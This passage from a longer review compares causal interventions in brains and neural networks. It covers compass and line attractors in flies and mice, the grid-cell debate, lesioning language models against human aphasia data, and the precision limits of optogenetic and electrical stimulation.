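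These interventions are matched and their results agree, although Cueva and colleagues call their comparisons with the fly largely qualitative. But the interventions only remove a signal, rather than setting the heading to a chosen value as the laser experiment does. The paper has no counterpart to that experiment. Such a test would activate the Compass units for 270 degrees while the network holds a heading of 90 degrees, then check whether its output stays at 270. The new heading should persist, because a bump survives without the Shifters' output but not without the Compass units' output.

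### Pushing activity along a line in the hypothalamus

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues ran a similar test on a line attractor in mice in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024). They studied a part of the hypothalamus involved in aggression, where activity had seemed to move along a line as an encounter became more aggressive. The equipment for stimulating single cells requires fixing the mouse's head in place, which prevents it from fighting, so they had male mice watch other mice fight.

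The researchers fitted a statistical model to neural activity from each of nine mice and found a slow dimension, which formed the line, and a fast one at right angles to it. After removing the other mice, they used light to stimulate the five cells that contributed most to one of the dimensions and responded reliably. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

If activity fades with a time constant T, the share that remains after 20 seconds is e^(−20/T). With T = 100 seconds, within the range Vinograd and colleagues observed for the slow dimension, 82 percent remains. If pulses 20 seconds apart each add one unit, the activity remaining 20 seconds after each pulse should be 0.82 units for the first, 1.49 for the second and 2.04 for the third. With T = 2 seconds, almost nothing would remain.

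In eight mice, pulses to the slow cells built up in this way. The build-up stopped after the third pulse, so the line probably has an end. In seven mice, pulses to the fast cells pushed activity off the line, and it returned to near where it had started. When the experimenters moved activity along the line before pushing it off, it returned to the new point. Stimulating randomly chosen cells outside both groups did not move activity along either dimension. The fitted model also accumulated simulated pulses along the slow dimension, although Vinograd and colleagues had fitted it only to recordings made without stimulation.

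They also stimulated 25 slow cells one at a time. Other slow cells became more active and stayed so for a while, even those more than 50 micrometers away, which the light was unlikely to have reached directly. About 36 percent of slow-slow pairs were coupled more strongly than any slow-fast pair. Across the eight mice, coupling strength accounted for 87 percent of the variance in how slowly activity had faded after a fight. It did not predict how quickly activity had risen, which suggests that signals from outside drive the rise.

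The stimulation didn't visibly change the mice's behavior, so the experiment supports the model of how the value persists but doesn't show that the value makes a mouse more aggressive. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a line attractor in the same brain area in female mice, where it appears and disappears with the oestrus cycle.

### Attractors that only the model has

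The line attractor in the hypothalamus was inferred from a model fitted to a small share of the neurons. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) ask when such models can be trusted, and cite the work of Vinograd and colleagues as one example. Qian and colleagues trained one simulated network to imitate another from the activity of only some of the second network's units. The trained network could work by a different mechanism even when the input was known exactly and the units in both networks followed the same rules.

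A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a recorded cell y simply follows an unrecorded cell h, whose activity fades over 100 seconds:

τ dy/dt = −y + h

With τ = 0.1 seconds, y fades at almost the same rate as h. A model that contains only y has to explain this slow fading by letting y excite itself:

τ dy/dt = −y + wy

The time constant is now τ/(1 − w), so w = 0.999 gives 100 seconds. The model fits the recording and has something very close to a line attractor, but the real cell y has no memory of its own. A push to y would reveal the difference, because its effect would disappear within a second in the real circuit but last for minutes in the model.

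A model of a simulated zebrafish in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) failed in a similar way. It relied on feedback within one group of neurons, whereas the true circuit used signals from another group. When the researchers pushed the model into an extreme state, it oscillated and settled at the wrong speed. A second model, which was given a list of the possible connections between the two groups but not their strengths, recovered the true interactions.

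Vinograd and colleagues pushed the slow cells' activity directly and the effect lasted, so these cells are unlikely to be only following a signal from elsewhere. But the persistence might still depend on a loop through an unrecorded area. Their simulations also needed chemical signals that last about 20 seconds. With τ = 20 seconds, self-excitation of only 0.8 gives a time constant of 100 seconds, so the connections need much less precise tuning than they would with fast signals.

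*CORNN* (2023) gives some reason to trust fitted models in general. Its fitted network correctly predicted the response to a new perturbation despite 10 percent subsampling of the original network's units and mismatched time scales. But the original network had an attractor, so the test shows only that fitting can preserve one. Fitting might still produce an attractor when the original network has none.

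Partial recording is less of a problem for the fly, since Kim and colleagues imaged the whole population of compass neurons and set its state directly. They did not image the other cell types in the circuit, so the connections they inferred may run through those cells.

### Grid cells and the designers' choices

A trained network may also resemble a brain because its designers chose settings that produce the resemblance. The best-known dispute over this concerns grid cells, which fire at locations that form a hexagonal lattice. Disrupting these cells impairs path integration, an animal's ability to track its position from its own movements. Several groups trained networks on path integration and found units that resembled grid cells, which suggested that the task itself produces them.

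Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most learned to do so to within ten centimeters, but few developed even one unit that resembled a grid cell. The outcome depended on how the networks were trained to report position. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grid cells, and neither did those whose output units each responded with a simple bump around one place. Grid cells appeared when each bump had a ring of inhibition around it, but only with certain settings.

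Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with the spatial frequencies k in the outputs. In one dimension, a plain bump has strength e^(−k²/2) at frequency k. This is greatest at k = 0, which is a uniform pattern with no spacing. Subtracting a bump twice as wide and half as high leaves

e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)

which is 0 at k = 0, about 0.47 at k = 1 and about 0.135 at k = 2. The strongest pattern now repeats at a definite distance, and the designer has set that distance by choosing the width of the bumps. When the outputs varied in size and number of bumps, as real place cells do, the networks still tracked position but the grid cells disappeared.

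Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, take the opposite view. They found hexagonal patterns in three quite different kinds of network, provided the outputs had inhibitory surrounds and activity (or, in one network, connection strengths) could not be negative. They consider these constraints biologically plausible, and their trained networks fitted neural recordings better than hand-designed networks did. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, repeated that networks almost never learn grid cells unless researchers insert them separately.

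Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the need for special settings a decisive objection, since the brain could use those settings too. They think the inhibitory surrounds are a bigger problem, because nobody has observed them in place cells. In their view, a network develops realistic grid cells when it has to integrate movement, encode position precisely and keep its activity low and nonnegative, so the task matters but isn't enough by itself.

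### How far the ring was built in

The criticism applies mainly to claims about single cells. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a brain and a network may share a few abstract variables if a task cannot be done without them. Heading is one, because a network that receives only a starting direction and turning speeds has to store its current direction. Both the fly and the network are therefore expected to have a heading variable θ, so the evidence for a shared computation has to come from how they store and update it.

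The fly's compass is probably the best-supported case of a high-level model that a brain and a network share. Experimenters have set the stored heading in the fly, and they have interfered with the cells that update it in both the fly and the network. In the hypothalamus experiments, researchers set a value just as directly, but they compared the mice with models fitted to those same mice or adjusted to match them, not with a network trained on a task.

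Researchers designed part of the ring structure in these models, and training produced the rest. Kim and colleagues chose the whole arrangement in their equations and fixed the bump's width to match the fly's. Cueva and colleagues supplied the circle through the inputs and outputs, which both use sin θ and cos θ, but training produced the separate Compass and Shifter units and the connections between them. The split between these units depends on the training data, since networks trained on faster turns had fewer Compass units. A second training method gave similar results, but only a search on the scale of the one for grid cells would show how often the split appears.

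The trained network's ring may also be connected differently from the fly's. While the network holds a direction, two dimensions capture 91 percent of the variance in its activity. This suggests a broad bump and perhaps the smooth, cosine-like connections of the global ring, whereas the laser experiments favored the local ring in the fly. An experimenter could test this by activating Compass units 90 and 180 degrees away from the bump and measuring how much input each jump takes. If the longer jump takes clearly more, the network and the fly both store a heading on a ring but maintain it with different patterns of connections.

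## Damage and stimulation in human language areas and in language models

Researchers can choose which cells to excite in flies, but most of the evidence about what human language areas do comes from strokes, whose location they can't control, and from surgery, where the patient's medical needs determine where the electrodes go. Language models are much easier to damage deliberately. In 2025 and 2026, several groups damaged them and compared the results with findings in people.

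### What strokes and surgery reveal

Most people's language areas lie in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. Researchers locate them with brain scans by finding tissue that responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) concludes that these areas are causally important for language and selective for it. Part of the evidence comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which damage confined to these areas seriously impaired language but largely spared arithmetic, reasoning and the ability to work out what other people believe.

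A lesion, unlike a scan, can show that a task depends on an area. But a stroke kills whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, often several areas and the fibers between them, so it is hard to tell which loss caused which symptom. The effects also vary widely between people. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used data from 278 people with aphasia, whose scores on a test of 175 pictures ranged from 0 to 175.

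On average, almost four years had passed since these people's strokes. By then other brain areas may have taken over some of the lost functions, so a patient's errors may reflect both the damage and the reorganization that followed. Reorganization can be extensive in young people. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that people who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery early in life can develop close to normal abilities.

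Direct stimulation avoids some of these problems. Surgeons who operate near language areas often wake the patient and pass a small current through the cortex while the patient names pictures. They try to spare any spot where stimulation makes naming fail. In 1989 George Ojemann and colleagues reported on 117 such patients. The sites that mattered for naming usually covered only one or two square centimeters, and their positions differed a lot between people. The effect ends when the current stops, so the brain has no time to reorganize, and the same patient's trials without stimulation serve as the comparison. But stimulation in language areas mostly interrupts language, whereas stimulation elsewhere can add something to experience, such as illusory faces. The effects of stimulation can also spread along fibers to distant tissue.

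In 2008 Nader Sanai and colleagues described 250 patients whose surgeons had used this mapping to guide tumor removal. A week after surgery, 56 had new or worse language problems, and 52 of those had recovered within six months. The recovery was probably due partly to reduced swelling and partly to reorganization.

### Removing language units from a model

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the scanner test to 18 large language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all twelve words long, and recorded every unit at the output of every layer. They then ranked the units by

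t = (m_S − m_N) / √(v_S/240 + v_N/240)

where m_S and m_N are a unit's average activity for sentences and for made-up words, and v_S and v_N are the variances. The units with the highest t counted as the model's language units. A version of Llama 3 with 131,072 units has about 1,300 in the top 1 percent.

In ten of the models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, they set the top 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 percent of units to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units, chosen at random from the rest, three times per model. Zeroing the top 0.125 percent lowered scores on three collections of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. Given "The quick brown fox", an intact Llama 3.1 continued "jumps over the lazy dog". With its top 1 percent of units set to zero, it produced "of An O of An O of", while zeroing random units did not change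 the sentence.

The same method worked less well for other abilities. Only three of ten models had units whose removal specifically hurt mathematical reasoning, and only four had such units for questions about what a character believes.

An article from EPFL, AlKhamissi's university, quotes a comparison between these models and people who have had a stroke, who often lose language "while everything else is intact". The experiment supports the comparison for the loss of language, but not for the survival of other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't do any task given in words, because it no longer understands the question.

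The units may also matter for a reason unrelated to language. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that some units have activity up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and that tampering with these units ruins a model's performance in general. The ranking might have selected them. The t-value gives some protection, since multiplying a unit's activity by 20 also multiplies its spread by 20 and leaves t unchanged. But a unit with large, consistent responses could still be selected, and zeroing it would do more harm than zeroing an average one. Random units with equally large activity would be a better control.

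### Why a specific loss is better evidence

Even with a perfect control, a decline in language ability is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because very different systems get worse when they lose a part they need. For example, replacing either intermediate variable with a coin flip lowers accuracy on the same-or-different task to 50 percent both in circuit H and in the rival circuit, which pairs the inputs differently.

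Suppose that 95 percent of models that share the brain's mechanism would get worse at language after such damage, and so would 95 percent of models with some other mechanism. Seeing the decline would then not change the odds that a model shares the mechanism. If a particular pattern of lost and spared abilities occurred in 80 percent of models that share the mechanism and 10 percent of those that don't, seeing it would multiply the odds by eight.

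Han and colleagues found such a pattern in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) that rely on different networks in the human brain. Every problem had a twin with a different answer, such as "the key is" and "the keys are", or 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron they estimated

effect ≈ (a_twin − a) × ∂M/∂a

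where a is the neuron's activity, a_twin is its activity on the twin problem, and M measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the twin's. If a neuron has activity 0.2 for "the key", 0.9 for "the keys" and a derivative of −3, giving it the second value should lower the preference for "is" by about 2.1.

They then took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another task, set these neurons to the values they would have had on the twin problem. This interchange intervention avoids the unnatural states that zeroing can produce.

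| Neurons changed | Drop in accuracy in the same domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

When the values of their language neurons were swapped, the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned well. This is much closer to the human dissociation between language and reasoning than the collapse that AlKhamissi and colleagues saw. The models probably kept reasoning well because those neurons encoded fine distinctions, such as singular or plural, and still had usable values after the swap, so the models could process the question. The resemblance to aphasia is incomplete because many people with aphasia also have trouble understanding the question.

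The result supports a simple high-level model in which language and several kinds of reasoning depend on separate parts, but it doesn't show how any of these parts works. Separate deficits also don't guarantee separate parts. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) cite a 1993 experiment by David Plaut and Tim Shallice in which damage to a small network produced opposite deficits even though the network had no separate modules.

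The division also depends on the method used to find it. Hanna and colleagues searched five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters for the smallest set of connections that could do each of ten tasks. Two tasks involving grammar or word meaning typically shared 15 percent of their combined connections, only slightly more than the 11 percent shared when one of them was paired with a task of another kind. However, the connections found for one grammar or word-meaning task did better on the other such tasks than on tasks of other kinds. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a similar problem with units selective for English or Chinese. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but in only five did removing the English units also hurt English more than Chinese. Which effects appeared depended on how a unit's importance was measured.

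### Training a model to lose its match to the brain

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 so that the models' activity no longer predicted brain scans, then measured how much language ability the models lost. The scans came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read stories from a radio show.

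Training combined two objectives:

L = 0.1 L_text + 10 L_brain

L_text is the model's usual error in predicting words. For L_brain, an added layer learns to predict the brain scans from the model's activity, while the rest of the model learns to make that prediction fail. Control models went through the same training with the scans in shuffled order, so there was no real match to remove. Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs of models that predicted text about equally well but differed in their match to the brain.

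The test used more than 200 datasets, each measuring how well a simple classifier could read a linguistic property from the model's activity. Overall, the controls did significantly better than the models trained to lose their match to the brain scans. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it just missed significance with the *Harry Potter* scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent for the radio-story scans, where training had removed less of the match. Averaged over all models, the differences within syntax, semantics and other subfields were not significant. Models trained to improve their match outperformed the controls in every setting, though they didn't always beat the original models.

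This experiment trains the model to make its activity worse at predicting the brain's. The training can change activity throughout the model, and the experiment neither disturbs a part of the brain nor identifies a corresponding part of the model. This matters for systems like P and Q from earlier, which both hold x₁ and x₂, although P outputs x₁ and Q outputs x₂. If P is the model and Q the brain, training P until its activity no longer predicts Q's would remove x₁ and x₂ from P, and P would fail at its task. That failure would show that P needed information that Q also has, even though they use it differently.

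Much of what predicts a reader's brain activity is information about the text, such as what the words mean and how they fit together. Removing this information from a model should make linguistic properties harder to read from it. The shuffled scans control for the training procedure but not for the loss of information about the text. A further control could remove an equal amount of this information from a third group of models, choosing what to remove without reference to the brain. If these models did as badly as the ones that lost brain-predictive information, the match to the brain would have no special role.

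### Comparing damaged models with people who have aphasia

The kind of error a damaged system makes is more informative than its score, provided that the researchers don't build in a resemblance to human errors. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate two types of aphasia. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and has little grammar, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but often makes little sense. They trained models on speech from people with each type, identified the units that contributed most to the training, and damaged the top 2 percent in the original models. Given the question "How are you today?", a model with Broca damage output "Yes". The targeted damage lowered scores on a clinical test more than random damage did, but in the ordinary model the score curves for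 the two types soon converged. They separated better in a model divided into "experts", only a few of which process each word. The researchers used aphasic speech to choose which units to damage, which makes some resemblance to aphasia less surprising.

Yang and colleagues instead tried to match the picture-naming answers of individual patients. They added random noise to the connections of one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures, and sorted its answers into seven categories, such as correct, related in meaning or not a real word. For 97.8 percent of the patients, some noise setting matched at least six of the seven rates, but this came from a search of 4,000 settings with 50 random versions of each. With five randomly chosen settings, the figure was 35 percent for patients and 26 percent for artificial profiles in which each category's rate was drawn separately.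 Confining the noise to the units that responded most to the naming task changed the share of good matches by only about one percentage point. Yang and colleagues therefore claim a match in outputs but not in mechanism.

The damaged model fails most clearly to reproduce the errors of some patients who most often substitute a real word that sounds like the target, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". These errors made up about 38 percent of such patients' answers but averaged at most about 8 percent of the model's, even with damage to the most susceptible layer. The model doesn't look up words by sound, so damage seldom leads it to a similar-sounding word.

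In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) fitted regressions that predict a person's brain damage from their errors, then entered the errors of a damaged LLaVA. In 67 percent of naming conditions, the predicted damage was more like that of the five people with the most similar errors than that of random patients, but the average gain in correlation was only 0.013. More importantly, any source of human-like errors should pass this test, and a list of invented error rates would probably do as well as LLaVA's errors. This is because the regressions describe which damage goes with which errors in people, and the predicted damage is compared with that of people who made nearly the same errors.

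Roll and colleagues had the strongest design because they scored people and models on the same symptoms and looked for differences as well as similarities. They zeroed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one of seven components of a layer. Doing this in five models with about a billion parameters each produced 112,426 outputs. They compared the outputs with 6,000 samples of human language, a sixth of them from people without aphasia.

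| Symptom | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In a smaller set that speech therapists had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Some kinds of damage resembled one type of aphasia more than another, which agrees with Wang and colleagues, but the differences between models and people were much larger.

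Some of the gap may come from the method, because another language model did most of the scoring and the damaged models always chose the likeliest next word, which encourages repetitive loops. Roll and colleagues also did not pair any model component with a brain area, so the interventions were not matched. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that any damaged language system will produce the familiar forms of aphasia.

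### Findings that rest on superseded models

The models damaged in these studies are far less capable than current ones; BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019. The claim that models lose language ability when they lose their match to the brain rests only on BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama. The evidence that zeroing a few language units destroys a model's language ability comes from models of at most 13 billion parameters, and the matches to individual patients come from LLaVA 1.6. The sentences designed to drive language areas also depended on a version of GPT-2.

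The model results are likely to change with model size, though the human evidence doesn't depend on these models. When Roll and colleagues zeroed components of a single layer in a model with 7 billion parameters, they detected no symptoms. Han and colleagues found that GPT-2, which can't do their reasoning tasks, separates language from everything else but not the kinds of reasoning from each other. The larger models separated the kinds of reasoning too, so AlKhamissi and colleagues' mixed results for reasoning and social units already look out of date.

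### A test in patients with implanted electrodes

Some people with epilepsy spend days in hospital with electrodes in or on the brain so that doctors can find the source of their seizures. Doctors often stimulate the brain through these electrodes to map language, and patients could agree to extra trials.

Suppose a patient sees one or two sheep and has to say either "The sheep washes itself" or "The sheep wash themselves". The noun is the same in both sentences, so only the verb and the pronoun show the number. In one high-level model, a single variable for number determines both words. In another, the speaker works out the number separately for each word. Without damage or stimulation, both models predict the same speech.

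Researchers would first find which electrodes record different activity for one sheep and two sheep, then stimulate at those electrodes with a current too weak to stop speech. Suppose the current erases the number on half of the trials, and the patient guesses on those trials.

| | Both words wrong | Only one word wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One shared variable | 25% | 0% |
| Two variables, current disrupts one | 0% | 25% |
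| Two variables, current disrupts both | 12.5% | 25% |

In 40 stimulated trials, there should be about ten double errors and no single ones if the current disrupts one shared variable, but about five double errors and ten single ones if it disrupts two separate variables. This difference can distinguish the two models even if the current spreads.

Researchers could give the same pictures to a language model that accepts images and look for a pattern of activity that encodes the number. On half of the trials, they could replace that pattern with its value from a randomly chosen picture of one or two sheep, which would match erasing the number in the patient. If errors came in pairs in both systems, one high-level model would have predicted both results.

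Two checks are essential. First, the patient should also show the number of sheep by pressing a button, in case the current disturbs vision or counting. Second, some trials should use "washed", which is the same for one sheep and two, because a speaker who hears a wrong verb may change the pronoun to match it. If the pronoun errors disappear on those trials, they came from matching the pronoun to the verb.

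The test would need many patients, because doctors place electrodes where they suspect seizures, and few of those electrodes will be at a useful site. Years of epilepsy may also have moved some language functions to unusual places, so researchers would have to locate the sites separately in each patient.

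## How precisely a brain can be set to a chosen state

A weak current might briefly erase the number of sheep while a patient plans a sentence, but it can't put a chosen number in its place. An interchange intervention has to do exactly that. Suppose a mouse is looking at vertical stripes, and an experimenter wants it to respond as if they were horizontal. The experimenter has to:

1. record the pattern that horizontal stripes produce in the cells that carry orientation
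2. write that pattern into the same cells, at the right moment, while the mouse looks at vertical stripes
3. leave every other route from the eyes to the response undisturbed
4. record what the rest of the brain and the mouse do next

Setting a brain to a new pattern of activity also requires removing the old one. Suppose ten cells respond to vertical stripes and ten others to horizontal ones. If the experimenter excites the horizontal cells while the animal is looking at vertical stripes, all twenty are active, a pattern neither stimulus produces alone, so the experimenter also has to quiet the vertical cells. In an artificial network, no separate step is needed because the new values overwrite the old ones.

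### Five methods compared

Most optogenetic experiments light up a piece of tissue and affect every cell there that makes the light-sensitive protein. Holographic stimulation instead splits an infrared laser beam into many spots and aims each one at a chosen cell. The protein responds only when it absorbs two photons almost at once, and the chance of that grows with the square of the light's intensity. The beam therefore largely spares cells above and below the target, where the light is less intense.

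| Method | Area affected | Timing | Direction of change | Number of cells | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | a chosen area, or whatever a blocked artery supplied | permanent | removal only | all cells in the area | any, but in people only through illness or surgery |
| Drug inactivation | about 2.5 mm across in monkey experiments | minutes to hours | down | well over 100,000 | mostly rodents, birds and monkeys |
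| Microstimulation | disputed, from under a millimeter to several | milliseconds | up at first, often down later | unknown, scattered among unaffected cells | rodents, monkeys, human patients |
| Broad optogenetics | one cell type, or tissue near the light | tens of milliseconds to start, sometimes hundreds to wear off | up or down, depending on the protein | from one small cell type in a fly to about 20,000 in a cubic millimeter | flies, mice, monkeys |
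| Holographic stimulation | chosen cells within a 3.2 mm square | pulses of about 10 milliseconds | usually up, or down with another protein | usually 10 to 60 at once, up to about 100 | mostly mice, a few cells in macaques |

The larger cell counts are rough estimates that assume 20,000 neurons per cubic millimeter. This density comes from a model of macaque touch cortex in *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination* (Jiang, Pancrazio and Smith, 2026).

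Lesions and drugs can only remove a value, and a drug's effects last too long to change only one stage of a trial. Microstimulation and broad optogenetic stimulation can add a signal at the right moment, but they excite neighboring cells together even if those cells normally carry different signals. Only holographic stimulation can reproduce a recorded pattern cell by cell, and so far it can reproduce only a small part of one.

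### Writing a pattern cell by cell

*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues, 2026) describes a microscope that records thousands of neurons across several visual areas of a mouse while stimulating chosen ones. It can alternate between stimulating groups of cells in two areas, with 19 milliseconds between pulses.

Each spot of light is about 9 micrometers wide, roughly the width of a cell body, and 32 micrometers deep. To measure the spot's effective size, the researchers moved it away from a cell until the cell stopped responding. The effective width was 23 to 38 micrometers and the depth 35 to 77, depending on the power and the preparation, so a spot can also excite a close neighbor. Other equipment is more precise but covers a smaller area. In *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*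 (2025), the effective width was about 15 micrometers, and light focused 20 micrometers above or below the cell had no effect.

Even accurately aimed light can excite a cell other than its target. *2P-FENDO-II* (2026), which describes holographic stimulation in freely moving mice, reports that the light-sensitive protein had spread from the cell bodies into the cells' branches. One branch was wrapped around a neighboring cell, so light aimed at that neighbor could also have excited the cell the branch belonged to.

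Abdeladim and colleagues also tested whether a pattern of activity produced by stimulation resembles a natural one. They showed mice stripes in four orientations and trained a classifier to identify the orientation from the neurons' activity. Then, with no stripes on the screen, they stimulated small groups of neurons in the primary visual cortex that preferred the same orientation. The classifier chose that orientation on 31.6 percent of trials, when guessing would give 25 percent. When it used only the activity of neurons in other visual areas, it chose correctly on 27.1 percent.

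Both results were statistically significant, but they are weak. If the classifier recognized the orientation on a share q of trials and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be

0.25 + 0.75q

This makes q about 9 percent for all neurons and 3 percent for the other areas. The stimulated groups contained only about ten cells, far fewer than real stripes excite, so larger groups might work better. For now, an interchange intervention in a network copies a state exactly, but the best equivalent in a mouse produces a state that a classifier seldom recognizes.

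Stimulating a small group of cells can change what an animal does. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application* (Hira and Isomura, 2026) reviews experiments in which mice noticed when about 14 neurons in touch cortex were activated at once. In motor cortex, stimulating about 20 neurons could start a movement, but stimulating about 10 could not. In another experiment, stimulating two cells from a group that had become linked through learning was enough to activate the rest of the group.

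This last effect could help an experimenter because the laser only has to start a pattern that the brain then completes, but it also means that the brain's own connections partly determine the final state. In most studies, exciting some cells suppressed their neighbors overall. Adding more lasers would have limited benefit. Hira and Isomura consider it difficult to control more than several thousand neurons with current laser power, and sustained high power can heat and damage tissue.

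### Where an electrode's current goes

In 1968 Stoney and colleagues estimated that a single 40-microampere pulse directly excites cell bodies up to 400 micrometers away, according to *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons*. On their account, a stronger current excites a larger ball of tissue. But in 2009 Histed and colleagues watched individual neurons respond to an electrode and found that the active cells were scattered, sometimes millimeters away, even at low currents. More current seemed to activate more cells within the same region instead of enlarging it.

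Kumaravelu, Sombeck and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile the two accounts with a detailed computer model in *Stoney vs Histed*. In the model, current excited cell bodies only indirectly, by starting impulses in axons, the fibers that carry signals away from a cell, that then traveled back to the cell body. A cell next to the electrode could therefore stay silent while a more distant one fired because its axon passed close to the tip. With more current, axons responded over a larger volume, as Stoney thought, while the active cell bodies stayed within about the same volume but became more densely packed, as Histed thought.

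This resolution is plausible, but it comes from a simulation of a single column of cortex. The version Jiang and colleagues used is only 0.4 millimeters wide, so it can't show how often an electrode excites cells several millimeters away.

The dispute also affects how to model the matching intervention in a network. The topographic network that guided stimulation in macaques adds activity that fades smoothly with distance and spreads farther as the current rises, consistent with Stoney's account. If Histed and Kumaravelu are right, the simulated stimulation should instead excite scattered units, and more of them at higher currents. The two versions might have similar average effects in a patch where all the cells prefer faces, but their effects could differ greatly where preferences are mixed.

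Electrodes can write fewer distinct values when the tissue they activate overlaps. Jiang and colleagues used the model to predict the volume of tissue that each stimulation pattern activates, then compared these volumes with earlier results from rats trained to tell two patterns apart. When two volumes overlapped by less than 1 percent, the rats were right 85 percent of the time on average. Above 20 percent overlap, their accuracy was close to chance. The comparison included only nine pairs of patterns, two of which paired a pattern with itself.

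Steering current between two electrodes might give finer control, but two conference reports from 2026 disagree on whether it does. Barkoczi, Nguyen and colleagues could shift the center of the activated group by changing how much current each electrode delivered. Provansal, Orlemann and colleagues found that steering current in mouse visual cortex did not separate the activity around one electrode from that around the other.

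The effect of a current also changes while it is on. Hughes, Stieger and colleagues (2025) stimulated mouse visual cortex for 30 seconds at a time. During that time, inhibitory neurons tended to become more active and excitatory neurons less active, so a long train of pulses does not hold a variable at one value.

Even a perfectly confined current may change several variables at once. *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys* (2024) grouped neurons in this small, deep brain region by their activity during decisions. A neuron was often closer to members of another group than to members of its own. Stimulation there affected decisions in several ways. If one group carries the evidence and its neighbors carry the threshold for deciding, stimulation changes both, and its effects on decisions cannot be attributed to either variable alone.

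### Silencing one place disturbs others

*Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* (Andrei, Debes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether inactivation turns off its target and leaves the surrounding tissue alone, as experimenters often assume. The study used light to suppress excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex of two macaques while the monkeys tried to detect faint patterns. It recorded activity both beside the light and about 300 micrometers away.

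Beside the light, firing fell by only about 25 percent on average and took almost 0.4 seconds to recover after the light went off. Farther away, 42.5 percent of the affected neurons became less active at every contrast. In the other 57.5 percent, activity either increased or rose at some contrasts and fell at others. Stray light can't explain these distant effects, because the distant neurons changed only when a pattern was on the screen, and their suppression began about 60 milliseconds later than beside the light.

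The monkeys' performance got consistently worse only when total activity fell at both places. When the distant effects were mixed, the changes in behavior were mixed too. An experimenter who had not recorded neural activity might have concluded that the area matters in one session and not in another.

If silenced cells normally excite their neighbors, a correct causal model predicts that the neighbors will change too, so changes in connected neurons are not always a fault in the intervention. But they create a problem for the alignment map when a whole layer of a network is set to zero to match the experiment, because the layer is uniformly silent while some of the brain cells are less active and others more active. Recordings would reveal the mismatch, but many inactivation studies, including the mouse sessions used to test the licking networks, recorded only behavior.

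Sudden silencing can also make an unnecessary area look essential. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky's laboratory trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. The rats could no longer do this after the researchers silenced their motor cortex with an injection of muscimol. When an injection accidentally damaged one rat's cortex, the researchers destroyed that part completely. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat still pressed the lever correctly.

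Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found the same conflict in songbirds. Silencing the brain area Nif badly disrupted the birds' courtship song, but after a permanent lesion of Nif the song recovered by itself within days. Sudden silencing disturbed activity in HVC, a song-control area that receives signals from Nif. After the lesion, HVC's activity returned to normal as the song recovered.

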